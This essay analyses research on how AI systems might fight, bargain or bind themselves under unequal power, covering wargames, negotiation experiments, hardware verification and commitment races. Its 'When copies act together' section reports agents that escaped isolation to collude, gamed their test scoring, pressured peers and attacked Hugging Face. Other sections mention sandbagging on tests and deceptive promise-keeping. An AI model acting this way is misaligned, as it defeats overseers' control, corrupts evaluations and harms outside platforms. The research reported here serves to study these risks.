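Theory alone can't settle whether a leading AI system that could disable its rivals would do so. Researchers have begun to study the question by giving language models roles to play. In these experiments, models have led rival states through crises, haggled over prices and shared a common resource. They often escalate, and the stronger ones usually get better deals. But a deadline or a limit on what one side may take can change their behaviour completely.

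### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested in simulated international crises tended to escalate at first, and that a 2025 study found much the same in 12 newer models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear states, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

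On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. The side that chose the more aggressive option gained territory, and a large enough gain ended the game. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would make a choice more aggressive than intended.

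Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the models were told that the crisis would end after 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Games with a deadline won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games, even though it had 57 per cent of the two sides' combined nuclear strength. It usually said it would show restraint and then did, so its rivals learned that they could take territory without much risk. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent of the time. In one of these, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities with nuclear weapons and won.

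All six of GPT-5.2's wins in its 12 games came in games with a deadline. If the wins had fallen at random among the games, the chance of this would be about 3 per cent. But the games with deadlines also had more desperate scenarios, including one in which Payne told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive, so time pressure may explain only part of the difference. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this. If so, a leading AI system that is peaceful in ordinary conditions might not stay peaceful in a crisis.

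Payne also concludes that superior strength is useless without the will to use it, which may go too far. In Payne's sample briefing, the side with 57 per cent of the nuclear strength has only 39 per cent of the conventional strength. GPT-5.2 was ahead in one kind of force and behind in the other, so its defeats don't show that a clearly stronger side can lose to a bolder one.

Rivals de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level acts, which included threats as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, not even a symbolic concession. The mildest choice any model made was to return to its starting position, which models did 45 times.

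Payne's rules gave the models little reason to compromise, so the game is weak evidence that AI models can't. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and a model that made a concession lost territory to any rival that did not. Combat weakened both armies, but victory depended on territory, so the two sides had almost nothing to gain by settling. A model could propose a ceasefire, but no outcome counted as a success for both.

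### Rising and declining states

Two of Payne's seven scenarios set a rising challenger against a declining leader, the situation that power transition theorists consider most dangerous. In all of these games, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted against them. Claude called the crisis its "decisive moment" when it played the rising power, and as the declining leader it argued that it must not look weak while other countries were watching. Payne regards this as strong support for power transition theory.

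The models may simply have been following their briefings. Payne told the rising side that this was its moment to challenge the established order, and told the declining side that appearing weak would speed up its decline. Claude also cited an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". Repeating such a warning shows that a model has understood its role, but it is weak evidence that the model would reach the same conclusion without the warning.

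The shift in power was also only described in the scenario. No rule made the rising state's forces grow, and combat could only shrink them. A declining leader that waited would not have seen its rival become stronger, although Payne had told it to expect that. To test the theory of commitment problems, a researcher would have to change the real odds during the game and let the rising side offer compensation. Payne's games also can't show which state would attack first, because Payne assigned the role of aggressor in advance. Payne ran at most six games of this type.

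Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. One newer test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Arms control is closer to power sharing because it gives rivals something to agree on.

### When agents attack first

Chupilkin (2026) designed a much simpler game for *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, which makes it easier to separate the causes of conflict. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing. Peace is next best, followed by a mutual attack, and the worst outcome is to do nothing while the other attacks. Any attack ends the game, so the victim never gets a chance to punish its attacker, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

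Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four conditions, 20 with each of four models.

| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents that don't know how long the game will last | 65 per cent |
| Three agents that don't know how long the game will last | 81 per cent |
| Two agents that know the game will last ten periods | 100 per cent |
| Two agents that can send each other messages | 43 per cent |

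Part of the increase with three agents may be due to there being one more agent that might attack. This can't explain all of it, because Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the ordinary two-agent games, but 30 per cent of its three-agent games ended in an attack. Balance-of-power theorists expect a third party to help keep the peace, but the third agent in Chupilkin's game couldn't act as an ally, because agents had no way to defend each other or join forces against an attacker.

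The agents that knew when the game would end often reasoned backwards. They expected an attack in the last period, when nobody would have a future to protect. This removed the reason for restraint in the period before, and so on back to the start. In 60 of the 80 games, the attack came in the first period. An AI system could reason the same way if it expects its developer to replace it in a few months or a rival to disable it by a certain date.

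Messages helped even though they were not binding. Some GPT-5 agents proposed that any agent wanting to end the peace should announce its attack one period in advance, which would have removed the fear of a surprise attack. Other agents used their messages to say that they were about to attack.

The choice of model made at least as much difference as the rules. Across all four conditions, 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 33 per cent of Sonnet's. The models behaved differently in the same position, whereas theories based on incentives predict that similar actors will behave similarly. The stability of an arrangement among AI systems may therefore depend partly on how their developers trained them. The game did not directly test the effects of inequality, though, because its agents were all equally strong.

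### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

Experiments on trade provide better evidence about unequal models. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a marketplace in which Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees, with a budget of $100 per person. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the models agreed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the run whose deals were carried out. In two other runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

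Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same person for $38. Yet people gave the two models' deals nearly identical ratings for fairness. Telling a model to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its results.

A weaker AI system could lose ground in this way without any threat or attack. If it traded a tenth of its resources with a stronger system every month and got 12 per cent less than a fair price each time, it would lose more than an eighth of its resources in a year, unless the trade brought it larger gains. Each deal might still look reasonable. Anthropic asked only the people, not the models, what they thought of the deals, so a weaker system might notice the pattern better than the employees did.

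*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a larger gap in simulated supply-chain deals. GPT-5.2 earned $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), models played a game about dividing a sum. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 when it made the proposals to GPT-4.1 mini, which struggled to negotiate a more equal split.

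Such gaps may also depend on how quickly a model agrees to a deal, not only on its capability. In the supply-chain experiment, Gemini-3-Pro earned $587 when it sold to Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, while Qwen3-Max earned $315 when it sold to Gemini-3-Pro. This gap is larger than the one between GPT-5.2 and its smaller relative. Deals took about half as many rounds when Qwen3-Max was the seller, so it may have earned less because it agreed more quickly.

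Negotiating skill is also different from leverage, which is how well a side would do without a deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied leverage by giving buyers and sellers better or worse alternatives and more or less time, but the models mostly ignored these differences. Sellers with poor alternatives still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one.

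This is a problem for the bargaining view, in which peace depends on each side getting about as much as it could take by force. If AI systems divided chips or votes as these models divided money, a weak system that bargained stubbornly might get more than it could take by force, and a strong one that gave way easily might get less. The strong system would then stand to gain by fighting. Newer models may be better at judging their own leverage, which would reduce the danger but also leave weak systems with less.

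### Groups with a boss or a king

Inequality can also come from the rules, when one member has rights that the others lack. Borah (2026) tested this with 11 models in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. In each run, four copies of one model shared a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. An agent could normally take up to $30 a round. The remainder then doubled, to at most $120, so a group that took no more than $60 a round could keep the pool full. If less than $12 remained, the pool was gone for good.

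Borah compared a group of equals with three kinds of unequal group. In the first, a boss had the same $30 limit as the others but chose last, after seeing what they had taken. In the second, a king also chose last and could take everything that was left. In the third, the king also told the others how much was in the pool, and could lie about it. The table gives averages for six of the models, each run five times in each version.

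| Type of group | Runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equals | 90 per cent |
| A boss and three workers | 47 per cent |
| A king and three peasants | 23 per cent |
| A king who could lie and three peasants | 13 per cent |

Most of the kings lowered their own scores as well as their peasants'. An agent's score for a round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what was left in the pool. Suppose the peasants take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. A king that takes all $75 scores 25 and destroys the pool. A king that takes only $15 scores 20 and the pool refills, so it can score 240 over 12 rounds. The best plan is to take $15 in each of the first 11 rounds and everything in the last, which scores 245.

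Among these six models, only GPT-4o and o3 ever kept the pool going under a king. In successful runs, their kings took very little at first and a large share at the end, similar to the best strategy from this calculation. Greater foresight could therefore make a dominant AI system more restrained for a long time and then suddenly less so. The restraint did more to protect the pool than to protect the peasants, who contributed nothing to it. The peasants kept their income because they moved first and the king could not stop them. A dominant system that could exclude the others would have had no reason to leave them anything.

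GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run with a boss, who could take only a limited amount, and in none with a king, who had no such limit. The two roles were otherwise the same. For this model, a firm limit worked much better than relying on the leader to restrain itself.

The king and its peasants in these groups were always copies of the same model, so the results show how unequal rights affect equally skilled agents, but not how a more capable model would treat less capable ones. Several of the models were also fairly old or small by 2026, and their failures may reflect poor planning more than what a highly capable system would choose.

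### Alliances and broken promises

Balance-of-power theory depends on alliances, but *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that there is hardly any work on how groups of language-model agents form coalitions. Some of the best evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. The rules let players promise each other anything and break those promises.

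In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They were more likely to keep promises to defend themselves or stay neutral, possibly because these were easier to keep. Models also betrayed their immediate neighbours more often than they betrayed other players, although neighbours were their natural allies early in the game.

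This pattern would favour a leading AI system over a coalition against it, because the coalition needs members that will help each other, while the leader only needs some of them to stay neutral. The exact rates may not carry over to other settings, because Diplomacy rewards a well-timed betrayal. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) adds that success in Diplomacy depends more on planning than on working with others, and introduces a simpler game of conquest in which players form and abandon short-lived alliances.

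A system's record of keeping small promises may be little help in predicting whether it will keep large ones. In Payne's tournament, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict. In the middle range, which included the first nuclear threats, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its rivals could see its recent record but still failed to adjust. An AI system that wanted to overturn an agreement could likewise keep to the minor terms for years to gain the others' trust.

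### When copies act together

All these experiments start with a fixed list of players, but a case from July 2026 shows that such a list can be misleading. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a partner from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through a shared store of software packages, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scoring. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

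The group developed a loose hierarchy. The agent that had set up the message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, in order to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose and pressured them to volunteer. The agents also developed rules for managing shared tools, but sometimes still came into conflict.

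This group had about 1,200 running copies but only a handful of models, and neither number is a good guide to how many independent actors there were. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, and names an unreleased internal model as the main one involved. The agents that sacrificed their own tasks behaved like parts of a single actor under the test of shared goals that Arbel and colleagues propose. But most agents also stood to gain from a way of cheating that worked for everyone, so self-interest could explain much of the cooperation.

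Copies of the same model can also fight each other. When Payne had Claude play against a copy of itself, nuclear weapons were first used on turn 4, and one side won by turn 7. In a different scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Whether copies act as one power or several seems to depend on their goals and circumstances, which can change after an agreement is in place.

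Treating coordinated AI systems as independent could hide a dangerous concentration of power. Suppose seven systems have one vote each and four of them secretly coordinate. Each has only about 14 per cent of the votes, but the four together have a majority. Such a group might form quickly, since more than 50 of OpenAI's agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. The same speed could help weaker systems form a coalition against a leader, if they could find each other before the leader noticed.

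## Whether AI systems can bind themselves before the balance of power shifts

A declining AI system may attack early because it expects to have to accept worse terms later. A rising system can promise to be generous, but that does little to change this expectation. It could also give up some of the strength it is about to gain. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that in a basic model with two fully informed states, shifts in power never cause war if the states can bargain over power itself. Whether unequal AI systems could bargain this way depends on which parts of their capability they can hand over, limit or share, and on whether their rivals can check that they have done so.

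### Bargaining over capability

Most models of war let the two sides divide only things they want for their own sake, such as territory. Chadefaux's model also lets them divide the military resources that determine who would win a fight. In each of two periods, one side proposes how to divide both, and the other side accepts or fights.

The proof finds an offer that both sides prefer to war. The offer freezes each side's share of the military resources, which keeps the odds of winning constant, and divides the territory according to those odds. In the earlier example, AI system A would win six fights in ten against a rising system B, and A could expect 0.48 from fighting and B 0.32. Under this offer, A gets 0.6 of the benefits and B gets 0.4. Because the odds don't change, the same division still suits both in the next period. This holds however large B's rise would have been, since the freeze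 prevents it.

States have sometimes made bargains like this. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the British and American battle fleets equal, is a clearer case. The United States had announced it would build a navy "second to none", but under the treaty it destroyed both old and unfinished ships. This reassured Britain more than a promise not to use the ships would have, because a navy takes years to rebuild.

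The European Coal and Steel Community regulated the industries that military power depended on. Arms control had failed to prevent Germany's rise in the 1930s, so in 1951 France, Germany and other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. It could fine members but not physically force them to comply. Still, its monitoring gave early warning of any military build-up, and its rules were precise enough that a lasting violation would have looked deliberate. Germany's economy could keep growing while its neighbours watched the industries it would need for a war. AI systems could similarly let each other grow while monitoring the data centres that matter most in a conflict.

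These cases don't prove that the bargains prevented wars, because nobody knows whether the countries would otherwise have fought. Chadefaux thinks such bargains are more common than the record suggests, because states often hold back without signing anything. That claim is plausible but hard to test.

Such bargains can also harm a weaker party, as the partition of Poland did when it compensated Austria for Russia's victories over Turkey after 1769.

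### Why such bargains fail

Some capabilities can't be handed over, such as the experience and morale of a state's soldiers. Chadefaux replies that these qualities mostly multiply material strength, so a state can offset them by giving up weapons. If an AI system's capability were proportional to its chips times the efficiency of its methods, a system that doubled its efficiency could cancel the gain by switching off half of its chips. But its rivals would have to know how much its efficiency had improved, and they can't learn that by counting chips.

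Capability may also grow in large, indivisible steps. A state's first nuclear weapon greatly changes its position, and the state can't give up half a weapon. Suppose AI system B would win 30 per cent of fights against system A without a new cyberattack and 80 per cent with it. A has reason to fear B if B keeps the attack, but B may be in danger if it gives the attack up. B might offset part of its advantage with other concessions, but only if it has something else of the right size to give.

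Another difficulty is that many benefits also add to power. Chadefaux notes that China might refuse to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. Computing power raises the same problem, because an AI system can use it to earn money or to prepare for a fight. Fearon found that rivals can still avoid war in this situation if they value the future equally, but Chadefaux shows that they may fail if the rising side is less patient.

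Suppose B would get 40 units of resources this period and 40 the next if it fights. To keep A peaceful, B has to accept 30 now, but it will get 60 next period. If B values both periods equally, it accepts, because 90 is more than 80. If B values a unit next period at only a tenth of a unit now, peace is worth 36 and fighting is worth 44, so it fights. A company close to bankruptcy might be this impatient, and so might an AI system that expects its developer to replace it.

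Third parties make concessions riskier. Suppose A and B have 50 units of capability each, and B gives 10 units to a declining system C. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's capability, B's chance against A falls from 50 to 44 per cent. B may prefer fighting C to conceding if what it could lose to A matters more. The problem gets worse as the number of rivals grows, although Chadefaux's model leaves out alliances, which could protect B.

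### What AI systems could limit or share

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways for states to keep AI from upsetting the balance of power. One is to cap the computing power each state may use to train a model. But better algorithms would still let a state get more from the same computing power, and a state with spare chips could use them to run AI systems that search for those algorithms.

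A cap on computing power used for training can even increase the leader's advantage in research. Suppose A has 1,000 units of computing power, B has 300, and neither may use more than 100 for training. A has 900 left for research and B has 200, which gives A an advantage of 4.5 to 1 in research, compared with 3.3 to 1 in total computing power. A cap on total computing power would avoid this, but the leader would have to give up much more.

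Rivals could instead cap what their models can do, as measured by tests. This would cover gains from better algorithms, but a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. A state with more chips could also run more copies of an equally capable model.

Algorithms and skill are hard to cap because their owner can keep them secretly. An AI system can delete a powerful model, whereas a state can't erase its soldiers' experience, but anyone who remembers how to train the model can make another. However, knowledge is easy to copy, so rivals can equalise it by sharing. If A finds a method that doubles its capability and shares the method with B, both become twice as capable and the odds stay the same. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could share access to their leading models, perhaps for a price, and let others run them on protected chips that prevent anyone from extracting the model. Ensuring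 that a state shares a model before using it would probably require a trusted intermediary.

AI systems could also agree to grow in stages. In the earlier ten-year example, B's rise could be peaceful if it took about nine months or more, because B had time to compensate A. If B's upgrade would normally take one month, B could agree to stretch it to about nine by installing it on a few machines at a time and letting A inspect each stage. B might accept this more readily than a permanent cap, since it limits B's growth for less than a year. Staging would not help if B could test the upgrade secretly and then install it everywhere at once.

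Leading and lagging states are likely to want different limits. A leading state would probably prefer to guarantee only that its AI won't threaten others' sovereignty, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents, and otherwise keep growing. Aarne and Petrie point out that a lagging state has reason to refuse this, because by the time someone invents a threatening technology the agreement didn't foresee, it may be too weak to demand new terms. It therefore has reason to press for a broader limit while it still has leverage.

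### Whether hardware could verify a limit

Limits on AI are hard to verify by ordinary inspection. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones. Aarne and Petrie propose attaching a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block forbidden computations. It would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it.

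If the processors enforce rules that no member can rewrite alone, the agreement can survive a member's change of mind. A state that wanted to leave would have to make new chips without the processors, which would give the others time to react. A rising system needs this kind of binding because its rivals would no longer have to rely on its future goodwill.

The rivals would still have to trust the processors. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards, and a state could try something similar with a chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival groups of states could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs didn't match. Each group could then trust the combination without trusting the other's design, though both would still need to trust the enclosure.

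Factories could also make compromised devices. If inspectors thoroughly tested one device in every thousand, chosen at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Secretly training a forbidden model would take many compromised chips, but stealing a finished model might take only one. Random testing is therefore much better at enforcing a cap on training than at keeping a shared model secure.

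Writing the rules may be even harder, because a chip would have to identify dangerous computations from technical information alone, and the danger often depends on what people do with the result. A numerical limit on training is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on preparing an attack.

Much of this technology doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and concludes that the ones treaties need most are also the least mature. For example, nobody has built a working prototype of a secure on-chip meter that counts the chip's calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could probably interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure mechanisms, and another 4 years to deploy them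 widely enough. In the earlier example of fast growth, a challenger went from 70 to 120 per cent of the leader's capability in about eight months. Work on the hardware would therefore have to start years before anyone knew which system would rise.

The guarantees also cover only chips that have the processors. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied how inspectors might find hidden sites. One satellite-image method found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough to run 10,000 H100 chips or the same computing power in other chips, but missed all the smaller ones.

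The table combines their findings with a calculation of how long each site would take to train a model, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The strictest of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, while others set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
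|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size | About 3 days | About 1 month |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | About 1 month | About 10 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 10 months | About 8 years |

A site too small for satellites to identify could therefore break the strictest limit in a month. If better algorithms halved the operations needed for a dangerous model every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ today would need about 10²⁴ in a little over three years. A limit meant to prevent it would have to fall just as fast, so even smaller sites could break it. Much larger sites could also go undetected if their operators concealed them, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

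Factories that make advanced chips are few and easy to monitor, so a strict regime could track nearly all new chips. Existing chips are harder to track, since perhaps a million of the roughly 20 million have no known owner. A hardware agreement would therefore work best between large systems that couldn't gain a decisive advantage from a small hidden site.

### Programs that read each other

AI systems could also make promises about their conduct that others can check by reading their code. Game theorists study this idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

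| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and score 1. Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses for it. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, both score 3. A player that replaced it with anything else would score at most 1, because the other player's CliqueBot would defect. Neither player therefore has a reason to change, and game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

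CliqueBot is fragile because even a harmless difference in wording makes it defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also analyses a more flexible program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. This seems circular when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, since each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves the problem. Roughly, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then one can prove the statement. A proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy would make it cooperate, so the theorem applies, and the two programs cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs.

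A more trusting program can be exploited. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When it plays DupocBot and both search equally far for proofs, DupocBot always defects and scores 5, while CupodBot cooperates and scores 0. A weak AI system that cooperated with a stronger one by default could be exploited in the same way.

The benefits of reading code disappear if a player can change what its program does without the other noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player can do it. If A can secretly swap a cooperative program for one that defects, it will do so to score 5 instead of 3. B foresees this and defects too, so both score 1. Testing A's program from the outside helps only if A can't tell the tests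 from the real situation.

Hidden tricks are a serious problem when AI systems are unequal, because the stronger system may be better at both hiding and finding them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict whether 239 short programs would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. With the programs' names scrambled, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a small Qwen model, even when the Qwen model reasoned step by step. Newer models may read such programs better, but the gap between stronger and weaker models could remain.

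Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs for repeated games. Programs written under instructions to use deception did not score much better than their opponents. All the programs came from the same model, Kimi K2, so this result doesn't show what a stronger model could do to a weaker one.

A real AI system is also much harder to understand than these programs. The systems could avoid this problem by handing one decision, such as when to release a shared stock of chips, to a short program that both can understand. The stronger system could also supply a proof of what the program does, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The weaker system would then only have to verify that the program controls the chips, which again raises the problem of trusting the hardware.

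### Building one successor

Two AI systems, A and B, could merge into a joint successor instead of making promises to each other. The obvious design gives each system's goals a fixed weight, such as 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, and has the successor maximise the weighted total.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights are generally inefficient if the two parties have different beliefs. Both can expect to do better if the successor uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party, and gives more weight over time to the party whose beliefs predict events better. Each party agrees to this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on whose beliefs are more accurate, because it expects to win.

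Suppose A and B start with equal weights. A thinks an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and B thinks the chance is 40 per cent. If it happens, A's weight becomes twice B's, or 67 per cent to 33. After three such events, A has eight times B's weight, or 89 per cent of the total. A weaker system that is worse at forecasting could therefore agree to a merger on equal terms and still lose most of its influence.

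If the weaker system knows that its forecasts are worse, it can avoid this by adopting the stronger system's beliefs, which would keep the weights fixed. But it would have to trust the stronger system to report its beliefs honestly. This problem doesn't arise in Critch's model, which assumes that each party already knows what the other believes.

Handing over resources is also risky, because a system that keeps a hidden copy or some secret chips could attack once its partner has given everything up. The two could transfer their resources in small steps and check each other's compliance after each one. In the earlier bargaining example, where fighting destroys a fifth of the resources, they would want every step to change either side's chance of winning by well under 25 percentage points. Small steps would not reveal a hidden copy, though, and the weaker system would probably find it harder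 than the stronger one to search for one.

### Races to commit first

The ability to make binding promises could itself cause conflict. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes two phases. In the first, a system can commit to part or all of the program it will use to bargain, spend more time preparing, or open or close the channels through which it learns about its rival's commitments. In the second, each system knows its rival's program, and the programs either agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands.

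Committing early can greatly benefit a system, especially a weak one. In the example where A can expect 0.48 from fighting and B can expect 0.32, suppose B is first to commit to fighting unless it gets 0.51. A then does best to accept the remaining 0.49, so B gets more than half of the resources despite being weaker. If A commits first, it can demand 0.67 and leave B with 0.33.

Suppose neither A nor B can see whether the other has committed. If neither commits, they split the surplus, so A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42. Each would gain 0.09 by being the only one to commit, but would lose only 0.01 by committing when the other has too, because giving in is hardly better than fighting. So each does better to commit unless it thinks its rival is more than 90 per cent likely to have committed. If each commits nine times in ten, both commit, and therefore fight, 81 per cent of the time.

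Smaller demands make committing less tempting. If A asked for 0.62 and B asked for 0.46, each would gain 0.04 if it alone committed and lose 0.06 if both did. Committing would then be worthwhile only if the chance that the rival had committed was below 40 per cent.

Even systems that commit only to what they think is fair can clash. *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post, describes two AI systems that each promise to punish bullies but use different theories of fair bargaining. Suppose A and B divide 100 chips, and A can use at most 60 of them. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains and gives each 50 chips. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides gains in proportion to the most each side could use, and gives A 37.5 and B 62.5. If A commits to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they demand 112.5 chips in total, and each sees the other as a bully.

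According to the post, even intelligent systems would feel pressure to commit before thinking the matter through, because waiting lets others commit first. People seldom make binding threats in ordinary life, but AI systems could find it easier because they can rewrite their own code and perhaps prove that they have done so.

Another post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally argued that a system could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author acknowledged a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought that a suitable commitment could keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. For example, two systems that demanded a total of 102 chips might each destroy a few chips instead of going to war.

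The systems could also agree in advance to renegotiate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that first make their usual demands and then, if the demands clash, look for an outcome that is better for both. Under certain assumptions, this can leave each side at least as well off as if it had given in completely. The paper proves that renegotiation can't always guarantee more than that. In the example above, renegotiation could save B from a war but might still leave B with only 0.33.

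Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study similar improvements when the parties can verify commitments only afterwards. They find that working out whether such an improvement exists is sometimes computationally hard, which could further disadvantage a weaker system. Checking afterwards also gives little protection to a system that a broken promise would destroy.

A simpler remedy is to make commitments binding only after a delay, so that two systems whose demands clash have time to withdraw them. Each might then wait for the other to withdraw first, but both would know that they were about to fight.

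### Whether a successor keeps the promise

A promise by one AI system may not bind the system that replaces it. States have the same problem when their leaders change. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval agreement in London that followed on from the Washington treaty. Many right-wing politicians and army officers regarded this as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Chadefaux notes that a declining state has to consider whether the next leader, as well as the present one, will keep an agreement.

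AI developers may replace their models several times a year, so this risk could build up quickly. If each new model had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's promises, the promises would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five replacements. A rival that expected to decline over several generations would give such promises little weight.

In DiGiovanni's model, a system can also make a commitment by building a successor that is bound to bargain in a certain way. For this to reassure a rival, the rival would have to inspect the successor before it took over and be confident that nobody would retrain it afterwards. A stronger system might be able to inspect a weaker one's successor, while the weaker one could not inspect the stronger one's. The two could reduce this difference by training their successors under joint supervision, but the stronger system would have to reveal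 some of its methods.

Limits on hardware last longer, because they apply to any model that runs on it. If a rising system has given up half of its chips, its successor has to replace them before it can break the agreement. The weaker side can watch for new chips and data centres even if it can't understand the successor's goals. A hardware limit can't stop the successor from finding a much better algorithm, so the two systems would have to keep adjusting the limit as their methods improved.

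## Voting rules, vetoes and outside guarantors

AI systems that have to keep adjusting an agreement need a way to decide on changes. They might vote, give every member a veto, or split up their work so they have less to decide together. None of these arrangements will stop a member from leaving if it could do better by force, unless someone can punish it for leaving.

### Votes and voting power

Suppose AI systems A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. A can reach 51 with either B or C. B and C together have only 50, so they can't pass anything without A. C's single vote is therefore just as useful to A as B's 49.

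The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting the winning groups that would lose if that member left. The winning groups here are A and B, A and C, and all three together. A is essential to all of them, B only to the first, and C only to the second. That makes five cases, so A has three-fifths of the voting power and B and C have one-fifth each. A small change in the votes or the threshold can change these shares greatly.

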